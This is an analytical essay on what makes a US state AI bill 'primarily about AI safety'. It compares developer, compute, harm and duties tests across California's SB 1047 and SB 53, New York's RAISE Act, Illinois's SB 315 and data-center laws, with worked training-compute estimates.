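# When is a state AI bill primarily about AI safety? Tests based on developers, computing power, harms and model evaluations

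## What the question asks and who has to answer it

American states enacted 159 laws on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2025 and another 109 by July 1, 2026, according to a count by New York University's Center on Technology Policy that Brennen reports in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Many of these laws cover a single use of AI, such as companion chatbots or health insurers' decisions. A handful aim to keep the most capable AI models from causing death or damage on a very large scale. People commonly call these "AI safety" laws, but they also use the term more loosely, and there is no settled test for which laws qualify.

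California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is the standard example. It applies only to companies that train the largest models, and its main requirement is that the biggest of these companies publish and follow a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". The full text, in the AI law database AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the bill lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

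Rhode Island enacted two AI laws in the same year, one on sexual deepfakes and one on political deepfakes, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). A deepfake is a fabricated image, video or recording of a real person. Laws like these usually apply to whoever makes or spreads the fake, whether it was made with one of the largest models in the world or a free phone app.

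SB 53 is probably easy to tell apart from a deepfake law, but bills that fall between the two are harder to classify. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 dealt with discrimination by algorithms, for instance in hiring. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a law built mainly on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objected that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". As EPIC uses the word, then, a law against biased hiring software can contain safety requirements. News coverage uses the word just as broadly. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes New York's law on the largest models as AI safety legislation, but also calls a law on how chatbots treat minors a "chatbot safety law".

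In the narrow sense, an AI safety bill is one meant mainly to prevent large-scale harm from the most capable AI models. The broad sense also includes bills that address harms to children, consumers and civil rights. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, defines AI safety as "managing the risks stemming from powerful AI models", which is close to the narrow sense.

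No statute or court ruling appears to use "primarily focused on AI safety" as a legal standard for choosing between the two senses, though the phrase sounds like one. The nearest wording is in SB 53, which overrides local rules "specifically related to" how the developers of the largest models manage catastrophic risk. That clause doesn't use the words "primarily" or "AI safety". It specifies a type of company and a type of risk, whereas anyone applying the looser phrase has to decide what it covers.

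### The terms in these laws

A foundation model, such as the model behind a general-purpose chatbot, is an AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Most of these laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is a company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A large frontier developer also passes a money threshold, which in California, New York and Illinois is $500 million in annual revenue.

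Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A chip that performed 10^15 operations every second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros), and ten thousand such chips running together at full speed would need roughly four months. CSIS expands FLOPs as operations *per second*, which is a measure of a machine's speed, but the statutes use the total number of operations. That total also includes later work on the model, such as fine-tuning (further training for particular purposes) and reinforcement learning (training by reward).

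A model evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The relevant evaluations here test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can give a novice usable help with a pathogen or break into a computer network unaided. SB 53 leaves the choice of tests largely to the company, which has to describe the thresholds it uses and publish a summary of its results. In an independent audit, an outside party examines the company's conduct rather than the model, checking whether the company has followed its own published safety framework. A bill can require either evaluations or audits without the other.

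Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, with a clause that describes the laws it overrides, and it usually adds a savings clause listing those it leaves in force. Courts can also infer preemption where a state law conflicts with a federal one. States can similarly override city and county laws, as the California clause on local rules illustrates.

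### The main state laws and where they stand

Four measures come up again and again. Their status in early December 2026 is as follows.

- California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024 and vetoed that September, was the first state or national bill focused specifically on extreme risks from frontier models, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*.
- California's SB 53, signed on September 29, 2025 and in force since January 2026, is the narrower successor, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls it the first state statute specifically targeting frontier AI safety and transparency.
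- New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025 and rewritten in March 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* confirms.
- Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026 and which starts to apply in 2027, is the first of these laws to require yearly independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

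New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The final version repealed and replaced the statute's original article (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*), so descriptions of RAISE from 2025 can be wrong about the law companies now have to obey. New York opened its registration portal for large frontier developers on November 10, 2026. Illinois has also staggered its dates, and the engrossed bill in Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays both the published framework and the first audit until January 1, 2028.

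After the rewrite, the three enacted laws are very similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as sharing one core template, and their definitions of catastrophic risk match almost word for word. A test that fits one of the laws will nearly always fit the other two, so we can't learn much from them about where the edge of the category lies.

### Four places where someone has to decide

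People who count AI bills must first classify them, and they disagree about how. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, found only a dozen AI safety bills, in nine states, or about 1% of the 1,102 AI bills it was following that October. It also counted 33 broad consumer-protection bills and 320 on deepfakes. The firm said it set the safety bills apart because they put duties on the developers of AI models, whereas most AI bills target "deployers", the businesses that use the tools. Its overview of New York law lists RAISE under "AI Safety", separately from the state's provisions on companion chatbots and sexual deepfakes.

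Another tracker gives no such number. *The State of State AI 2025* (2025), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, focuses on legislation that affects industry and leaves out hundreds of bills that only mention AI in passing or create task forces. *The State of State AI 2025 SUPPLEMENTAL* (2025) sorts the bills that put direct duties on industry under four headings: specific technologies, specific uses or contexts, liability and accountability, and miscellaneous. The scheme is reasonable for a company that wants to know which rules affect its products, but a reader cannot use it to count AI safety bills because safety is not one of the headings.

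The count of state AI bills matters mostly in political argument. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the savings rest on the group's own assumptions. CCIA's count of enacted laws is also 28 below the New York University figure for the same year, though part of the gap may be due to CCIA publishing in November. More importantly, the total number of bills is a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers, since only three states have enacted laws like SB 53.

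Legislatures classify bills for their own purposes, by title and by committee. Many state constitutions have a single-subject rule, and courts may strike down some or all of a bill that breaks it. The subject need not be safety. SB 53 is formally an act "relating to artificial intelligence", according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The original RAISE bill was an act "in relation to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models", according to BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025), and the Illinois act is one "concerning business". All three descriptions are broader than "AI safety", which gives drafters room for related provisions. For example, SB 53 also sets up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which fits better under "artificial intelligence" than under "catastrophic risk".

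Committee assignments sort bills into broader categories. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored RAISE, also introduced a bill to stop algorithms from discriminating against protected groups, and the Assembly sent it to its Committee on Consumer Affairs and Protection (New York State Senate, *New York artificial intelligence consumer protection act*, 2025). In these assignments, the label determines which members hear a bill first but doesn't affect whether the bill is valid.

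The question matters more in court, where the answer can decide whether a law survives. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's act, but the state rewrote it before any court ruled, Broadband Breakfast reports. A judge who applied the commission's theory would look for a conflict with federal law, and whether the state law was mainly about safety would matter only to the extent that it affected that conflict.

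California's clause on local rules comes closer to making a court decide what a law is about. An ordinance requiring frontier developers to file their bioweapon assessments with a city's health department would be "specifically related to" their management of catastrophic risk, so SB 53 would displace it if the city adopted it on or after January 1, 2025. A city ordinance on hiring software would survive. An ordinance requiring every large AI company to report any serious accident would be a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether a rule that broad was still "specifically related to" frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk. On Davis Wright Tremaine's reading, Illinois has avoided much of this difficulty by reserving AI regulation in general to the state.

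Congress has to decide in advance which state bills count as AI safety bills. It has passed no statute that preempts state AI laws, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. The leading House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would as introduced bar new state obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, but exempt rules that protect minors. A state bill on catastrophic risk would therefore be barred, while one on children and chatbots could be exempt, so a sponsor who would usually want the safety label would have reason to avoid it. Brennen points out that Trump's executive order also listed child safety among the subjects that federal preemption should not cover.

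Some state legislators accept a division along those lines. Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of the Utah House, told a Washington panel in December 2026 that states should keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Lori Trahan, the House bill's Democratic co-author, is meanwhile reworking it so that it would override only less stringent state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If that version passed, a state would have to show that its law was stricter than the federal one, and calling it a safety law would not be enough.

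### The rival tests

Fiefia's own bill is a good one to try a test on. Utah's HB 286, which died in the state Senate in 2026, reached only developers that train models above 10^26 operations. It would have required the large ones to publish a safety plan and also, for widely used chatbots that minors could foreseeably reach, a child protection plan, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes. Whether it was primarily an AI safety bill in the narrow sense depends on which of these tests one applies:

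- Under a developer test, a bill qualifies if its duties fall on the companies that build frontier models, and not on businesses generally.
- Under a compute test, it qualifies if a set amount of training compute determines whether the bill applies.
- A harm test looks to the injuries a bill is written to prevent, and in its strict form admits only catastrophic ones.
- A duties test turns on what developers must do, such as evaluate models for dangerous capabilities, undergo audits or report incidents.
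- A predominance test weighs the bill's contents against each other and requires safety provisions to make up the greater part.

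## Tests based on who is covered: frontier developers and compute thresholds

Utah's HB 286 meets both the developer test and the compute test. The two tests usually give the same result because the state laws define a frontier developer by the compute it has used.

The argument for classifying a bill by whom it covers is that a legislature worried about biased hiring or fake images has little reason to exempt almost every company whose software can produce them. If a bill binds only the few companies that train the largest models, its sponsors probably fear something that only those models can do, and a bill this narrow can hardly be general technology policy. While SB 1047 was before the legislature, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) wrote that Colorado's act regulated models by business sector or application, whereas SB 1047 covered them by complexity. The Colorado act could cover a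 résumé-screening tool whatever the size of the model inside it. SB 1047 would have put its duties on the developer of that model, and only if the model was large enough.

The inference was especially strong in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047* (2024), described the bill's target as catastrophic harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". A bill about such models is unlikely to be a response to complaints about products already on sale.

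Coverage is also easy to check because anyone can look up a definition, whereas purpose depends on what legislators had in mind, which may have differed among them. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the commentator thezvi summarized the bill's coverage as depending on whether a company trains a model needing $100 million or more of compute, or spends $10 million or more fine-tuning one (with a further category for operators of very large computing clusters). SB 53 makes this kind of clarity a goal in its own right by requiring California's Department of Technology, when it reviews the law's definitions each year, to consider how early a company can tell whether the law applies, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

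The stated purposes of the laws enacted so far match their coverage. SB 53's findings, in the text at AGORA, refer to alerting the public to serious risks from "the very most advanced" systems while avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor of Illinois's SB 315, said in a statement from Illinois Senate Democrats that the law puts safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". It is harder to tell whether one could have inferred that purpose from the coverage alone.

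### The scope clauses compared

The table shows six versions of the coverage rule. Three are from the enacted laws. The others are from the final text of SB 1047, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024); the RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025); and the federal bill as introduced, in U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The amended RAISE definitions come from the bill text published by the New York State Senate (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* groups Illinois's definitions with those of California and New York.

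| Measure | Models that count | Companies with the fullest duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 operations costing more than $100 million; or a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million | Anyone who trains such a model, with no revenue test |
| SB 53 (2025) | Foundation models above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, affiliates included |
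| RAISE Act as passed (2025) | More than 10^26 operations costing more than $100 million; or a model distilled from one of these at a cost above $5 million | Developers that have trained at least one such model and spent more than $100 million on compute for them in total |
| RAISE Act as amended (2026) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| SB 315 (2026) | Foundation models above 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million |
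| FRONTIER Act, "large" tier (bill) | Foundation models above 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" tier (bill) | Same as the "large" tier | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending |

Every row contains the figure 10^26. Foley & Lardner pointed out that SB 1047's threshold mirrored the one in President Biden's executive order on AI. Later drafters kept the number but changed nearly all the provisions around it.

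SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act set their money thresholds by what a company spends on compute, which is fairly directly connected to the model. The biggest change is that SB 53, SB 315 and the amended RAISE Act use a company's revenue from any source instead. A supermarket chain with enough grocery sales would therefore qualify as a large frontier developer if it trained a model above the compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act uses both revenue and spending, recalculated on the first day of each month. Its lower revenue figure averages about $17 million a year, compared with the states' $500 million, so for most companies the $1 billion in AI spending would be the harder condition to meet.

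Drafters have also disagreed about whether companies below the revenue threshold should have any duties. Under the three state laws, a company that passes the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold is still a frontier developer, but has fewer obligations. An earlier federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have exempted many of these companies because, according to Future of Privacy Forum, it counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier developer has no revenue condition, and the $50 million figure now appears only in the "large" tier.

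Some bills of this type have no compute threshold. Phillips-Robins and Singer describe a 2025 Michigan bill that covered developers that had spent at least $100 million in total on training and at least $5 million on a single model. It would pass the developer test but fail the compute test, although its contents closely resembled those of SB 53. (They write that New York's bill also avoided a FLOP threshold, but the text that passed has one in its definition of a frontier model.) When the two tests disagree on a bill like Michigan's, the developer test seems to give the better answer, because spending and compute thresholds are both ways of identifying the same companies.

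### How California narrowed SB 53

In early July 2025, SB 53 had no financial threshold. It defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained, or started to train, at least one foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. The bill would have let the attorney general replace that definition by regulation from 2027. In its July 16 analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding an annual revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups.

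By September the bill had changed again. The committee's next analysis, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) of September 11, lists the changes and gives their purpose as "to address opposition concerns". Three of them directly affected coverage.

The final law raised the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer from the July proposal's $100 million to $500 million. A company with $300 million in revenue would have had the full set of duties under the proposal but has a shorter set under the final law. A developer with $50 million in revenue would have had no duties under the proposal, which applied only to large developers. The final law requires it to publish a basic transparency report and to report serious incidents.

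The enacted bill also limited its duties to frontier models, dropping foundation models below the compute threshold. The July text had covered all of a company's foundation models if one was very large, though the company could exclude some by explaining in its safety protocol that they posed no material catastrophic risk. The enacted law encourages but doesn't require a large frontier developer to report a critical safety incident involving one of its small models.

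Lastly, legislators removed the attorney general's power to rewrite the definition. The Department of Technology must now recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. Even under the July version, the attorney general could not have extended the definition to developers that were poorly resourced or well behind the frontier without new legislation. If such developers turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general was to send the legislature a proposal.

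The committee says the $500 million figure was chosen to meet objections to the bill, and its analysis includes no finding that danger begins at that level of revenue. SB 53's purpose stayed much the same between July and September, but fewer companies had full duties under the later version. So a narrow scope clause is evidence of how much opposition a bill's authors met as well as what they were worried about.

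New York went through something similar. In her memorandum on the first RAISE Act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendments addressed this by adopting California's definitions. New York also exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research on AI models, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium. A university's model would be no safer than a company's model of the same size and design, so these exemptions presumably serve research policy.

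### Working out which side of the line a model falls on

None of these laws says how a developer should count operations. A common approximation for the main training run is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that it trains on. The 6 comes from the operations each parameter takes part in per token, which are about two when the model makes a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when training calculates how to adjust the parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those go into the formula.

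Take an invented model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 45 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.5 × 10^13) = 1.08 × 10^26

This is just over the threshold. With 15 trillion tokens, the same design comes to 3.6 × 10^25 operations, a little more than a third of the threshold. These laws regulate by the amount of training computation, and it is slightly misleading to say they regulate by model "size", since the two models have the same number of parameters.

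Under SB 53, later training can push a model over the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose the developer stops at 40 trillion tokens, having used 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. A reinforcement learning phase of 5 × 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what the developer has already used, brings the total to 1.01 × 10^26. The model is now a frontier model, although it has no more parameters than before. If the developer had planned this phase from the start, it would have been a frontier developer when training began, because the definition includes anyone who has begun training a model and intends to use that much compute.

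The result is less clear when someone else does the fine-tuning. If a startup downloads the 1.08 × 10^26 model and adapts it for legal research, the adapted model is still a frontier model on the most natural reading, because the original run counts towards its total. But the startup is probably not a frontier developer. SB 53 defines one as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold, and the startup has used almost none. SB 1047 dealt with the same problem by setting a separate threshold, under which anyone fine-tuning a covered model became the developer of a new one only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

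Whether SB 1047 covered a model also depended on the price of compute. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a figure that allows for chips seldom running at full speed. The 45-trillion-token model then needs 75 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the run costs $150 million and SB 1047 would have covered the model, but at $1.30 an hour it costs $97.5 million and the bill would not have covered it. As compute became cheaper, a model would have needed more of it to reach the $100 million threshold in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act. SB 53 has no cost threshold, so its 10^26 figure will cover cheaper and cheaper models unless the legislature raises it.

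Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that the switch to a revenue test narrowed the group of large frontier developers. That is probably true in most cases, but the switch can also bring in a company that the original act left out. A company with $800 million in revenue, whose only model above the compute threshold was the $97.5 million one, would have been outside the original act but is a large frontier developer under the amended one.

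### Newsom's veto and the problem of small models

Governor Newsom's veto message on SB 1047 contains the best-known objection to such thresholds. He argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by focusing on the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He added, in a passage that the committee's July 2025 analysis quotes, that any framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself".

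These are two separate complaints, and they call for different changes. If small models can also cause catastrophes, then a law against catastrophes should cover smaller models too, and it would still be an AI safety law in the narrow sense. If the main concern is where people use AI, then the law should sort systems by application, which is roughly what Colorado did. A bill redrafted this second way would look less like an AI safety bill on the developer test.

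Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, with the 10^26 threshold intact. One explanation is that poor targeting matters less when the duties are lighter. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whereas SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish their plans and follow them. If this is right, Newsom's veto objected to relying on compute for heavy obligations, which doesn't rule out using it to classify bills.

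The technical part of the objection has held up reasonably well. Training compute is an input, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less of it. Phillips-Robins and Singer report that critics of SB 1047 warned that a rigid threshold could capture routine development while missing smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training. California's legislature conceded the second point in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

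New York's first version tried to close part of this gap by covering knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs to give it similar abilities. Training a distilled model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about one-sixteenth of the threshold. At the chip speed and $2 price assumed above, it would cost about $8.75 million, so the model would have counted as a frontier model under the act's $5 million line.

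The clause had limited reach because the act's duties fell only on large developers, which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A small company that distilled somebody else's model for $8.75 million would have had a frontier model but no duties under the act. The clause therefore mainly affected small models made by companies that were already large developers. The amended act drops it, and neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act has an equivalent in its definition of a frontier model.

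### Well-funded labs and secret numbers

Revenue thresholds can miss AI companies that raise billions from investors long before they sell much. For example, a lab could spend $3 billion on AI over three years, earn $40 million in that time, and train the invented 1.08 × 10^26-operation model for $150 million.

SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have covered this lab in full because both based coverage on the cost of compute. Under SB 53, SB 315 and the amended RAISE Act, the lab is an ordinary frontier developer with fewer duties, and doesn't have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would also leave it out of the "large" tier. The lab has spent three times the required amount on AI, but the bill also requires revenue above $50 million. This is a strange result if these laws exist to prevent catastrophes, because having few customers doesn't make a developer's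 model less dangerous.

Conversely, a company that earns $2 billion a year and has spent $900 million on AI over three years could be a large frontier developer in Sacramento but fall below the "large" tier in Washington. So "frontier developer coverage" can refer to different groups of companies, even among bills that share the 10^26 figure.

It is also hard for outsiders to check whether a model crosses the threshold. The formula uses a parameter count and a token count, and the developers of the leading closed models of 2026, whose weights are not released, generally publish neither. SB 53's basic transparency report must give a model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, but not its training compute. Outsiders can estimate the compute, but for a model near the threshold, an error of a few per cent could put it on the wrong side.

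New York partly addresses this by requiring its financial services department to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. The list will show the public which companies accept that the law applies to them, but it won't include a company that wrongly believes it is below the threshold.

This secrecy is a bigger problem for enforcement than for the coverage tests, because a reader can classify SB 53 from the wording of its definition, without any company's training records. However, the argument from coverage also relied on the factual claim that the law binds only a few companies. That claim gets harder to verify as more developers approach the fixed compute threshold without publishing how much compute they use.

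### Choosing whom to regulate

Supporters of thresholds can reasonably answer most of these objections by saying that a threshold selects whom to regulate and doesn't have to measure danger. Bank regulators use size to choose which banks to stress-test because size is easy to observe and the failure of a large bank would do the most harm. They don't assume that size by itself makes a bank fail. SB 53 works similarly. Compute and revenue determine which companies must have a framework, and the framework must then explain how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. If a model above 10^26 operations is harmless, its developer has only done some unnecessary paperwork. On this view, missing a dangerous model below the threshold is the more serious mistake, but a legislature can accept that risk for a while if nearly all of the most capable models are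 above the threshold.

The instructions for updating the thresholds show how far each legislature relied on this reasoning. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology is to recommend definitions that fit models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" and developers that are "well-resourced", terms that describe position and wealth rather than risk. The June 2024 committee version of SB 1047 directed its regulator to target the models posing the greatest risk of enabling critical harms. The FRONTIER Act goes further, since its thresholds are meant to cover models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude all others.

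The reply therefore helps the federal bill less, because that bill's thresholds are meant to track danger. An under secretary of commerce would review the figures at least every two years, but could only raise them. If an efficient model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations gave real help with a biological weapon, the under secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it, even though the bill's own criteria would support doing so.

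The reply weakens the case for using coverage tests to classify bills, though its supporters don't usually mention this. The argument for those tests was that a legislature would single out frontier developers only if it feared what their models could do. But if the threshold is a practical way to find companies that are few, rich and easy to identify, a legislature could use it for many other reasons.

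### Frontier coverage for other purposes

A law can pass the developer and compute tests without being about AI safety. The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 would have required developers selling access to a covered model to publish a uniform price schedule, and would have prohibited them from unlawful discrimination and anticompetitive conduct in setting prices or granting access. These were competition rules, but they applied to the same developers as the bill's rules on weapons of mass destruction, so coverage alone could not distinguish the two. A legislature could also tax companies that train models above 10^26 operations and spend the proceeds on schools, or require those companies to list the copyrighted books in their training data. Neither would be an AI safety law, even in the broad sense.

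Covering only frontier developers has also become weaker evidence that a bill is primarily about AI safety. In 2024 the models above the compute threshold were hypothetical, so a bill about them was almost certain to be about future dangers. Illinois Senate Democrats now say SB 315 covers companies developing models "such as ChatGPT and Claude", which are everyday consumer products. Someone who wanted to protect teenagers from the most popular chatbots could sensibly start with the same companies. HB 286 did this in part with its child protection plan, though a reader could not tell that from its scope clause.

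Frontier coverage is not strictly necessary either. If California passes the additional legislation anticipated in SB 53's findings, on catastrophic risks from smaller developers' models, that law would fail the compute test and probably the developer test too. Yet it would address the same dangers as SB 53, and it would be odd to deny that it was about AI safety just because dangerous models had become cheaper to build.

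Coverage is more useful for ruling bills out than for ruling them in. If a bill's duties fall on every employer that uses hiring software, or on anyone who shares a deepfake, it is very unlikely to be an AI safety bill in the narrow sense, and a reader can see this quickly from the definitions. A bill that binds only frontier developers is a good candidate, but a reader can't tell from the definitions whether it is meant to prevent a catastrophe, lower prices or protect children. That depends on what the bill requires of those developers and which harms it names.

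## Whether rules about computing power are safety rules

The threshold of 10^26 operations determines which developers a law covers, but it doesn't regulate their use of computing power. SB 53 sets no limit on how much computing power a developer may use. A developer that used 2 × 10^26 operations for one model and 4 × 10^26 for the next would have the same duties as before.

Other state provisions regulate or supply computing power, and people call all of them compute policy. Some would put duties on companies that run large computing clusters, while others set up public computing projects for universities and startups. The largest group deals with data centers. Montana has also enacted a law protecting a "right to compute". Whether any of these is an AI safety provision in the narrow sense depends on why the legislature addressed computing power.

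### Customer checks at large clusters

SB 1047 would have put separate duties on anyone operating a "computing cluster". The final text, in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defines this as a set of machines that is networked at over 100 gigabits per second, has a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, and can be used to train AI. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

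The duties applied when a customer used enough computing resources to train a covered model. The operator had to record the customer's identity, payment method and business purpose, then assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It had to check again each time the customer used that much computing power. It also had to log the customer's IP addresses, keep compliance records for seven years, and be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called these "know your customer" requirements, a term borrowed from banks' identity checks.

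These duties were fairly light. An operator would not have had to turn away a customer planning to train a covered model, and would have had to tell the state about the customer only if the attorney general asked for the records. The bill required operators to be able to shut a customer down but did not specify when they should do so. The maximum penalty was $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a combined limit of $10 million for related violations.

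The case for calling this a safety rule is that computing power is the easiest ingredient of a dangerous model to govern. People can copy and move code and data unnoticed, but a hundred thousand chips running together fill a very large building, and few companies can afford one. The operator is also an outsider who can notice a huge training run while it is happening, even if the developer has told nobody. Similarly, some governments make sellers of ammonium nitrate fertilizer record their buyers because the fertilizer, though harmless on a farm, can be used to make bombs.

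SB 1047's cluster definition left a gap, though. Ten thousand chips running at 10^15 operations per second each would reach 10^26 operations in about four months, but they have only a tenth of the capacity in the bill's definition. A developer could therefore have rented a cluster of that size and trained a covered model without any customer check, although its own duties as a developer would have been the same. SB 53 has no duties for cluster operators.

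### Power, water and land

Most state laws about computing hardware don't concern what AI models can do. Brennen reports that states had enacted 28 data-center laws by July 1, 2026. New York University's center counts these separately from the 109 AI laws, and adding them would raise the AI total by about a quarter. Brennen writes that state data-center legislation had done little beyond granting tax incentives for the previous 15 years.

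Many of this year's laws give states more control over how companies build and run data centers. Some protect other electricity customers from higher bills. Others add oversight, such as Alabama's review of contracts for very large electricity users and Idaho's limits on where data centers can buy cooling water. Washington and Maine cut back tax breaks. The president's executive order exempted state laws on compute infrastructure from the preemption it proposed, so legislators had some reason to think these laws would not be preempted.

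Oklahoma's HB 2992, for example, which Governor Kevin Stitt signed on May 11, requires electricity suppliers to write separate terms for large customers such as data centers and cryptocurrency mines, according to KGOU's *Stitt signs bill to prevent higher utility costs from data centers* (2026). The law applies to new facilities adding at least 75 megawatts of demand, according to *Data Center Customer Ratepayer Protection Act of 2026* (2026) by the Oklahoma Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator. A developer that buys land for such a facility outside a municipality or industrial park has 60 days to notify the commission, the county and the adjacent landowners by certified mail. *Ratepayer Protections Signed Into Law* adds that failing to give notice costs $1,500 a day, and that large customers must sign contracts to pay for their infrastructure over ten years.

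In the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Boles, Green Applaud Governor for Signing Bill Protecting Consumers* (2026), Representative Brad Boles, one of the bill's sponsors, justified it by saying that the cost of the industry's growth should not "fall on hardworking families and small businesses".

A count of "compute" laws for the first half of 2026 would therefore yield 28 laws, mostly about utilities, water, taxes and planning. Of the three state frontier laws, only New York's rewritten RAISE Act falls in that period, because the governor of Illinois didn't sign SB 315 until July 6. The count would mainly measure states' concern about electricity prices. A keyword search wouldn't fix this, since "audit", "disclosure" and "artificial intelligence" also appear in data-center legislation.

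### Asking what the rule is afraid of

Computing power is an input to dangerous models that governments can regulate, but most state rules about it concern electricity bills and land. It is therefore more useful to ask whether each provision regulates computing power because of what a model trained with it could do than to decide whether compute rules in general are safety rules.

The text of a law often shows whether a rule about computing power is a safety rule, even without evidence of what legislators intended. One test is whether the rule would still apply to hardware that uses just as much electricity but can't train an AI model, such as specialized bitcoin-mining chips. Oklahoma's law would apply to these chips because it names cryptocurrency mines alongside data centers. SB 1047's definition of a cluster includes only machines that can train AI, and its customer checks begin only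 when a customer has enough of them to train a covered model, so the checks would not apply.

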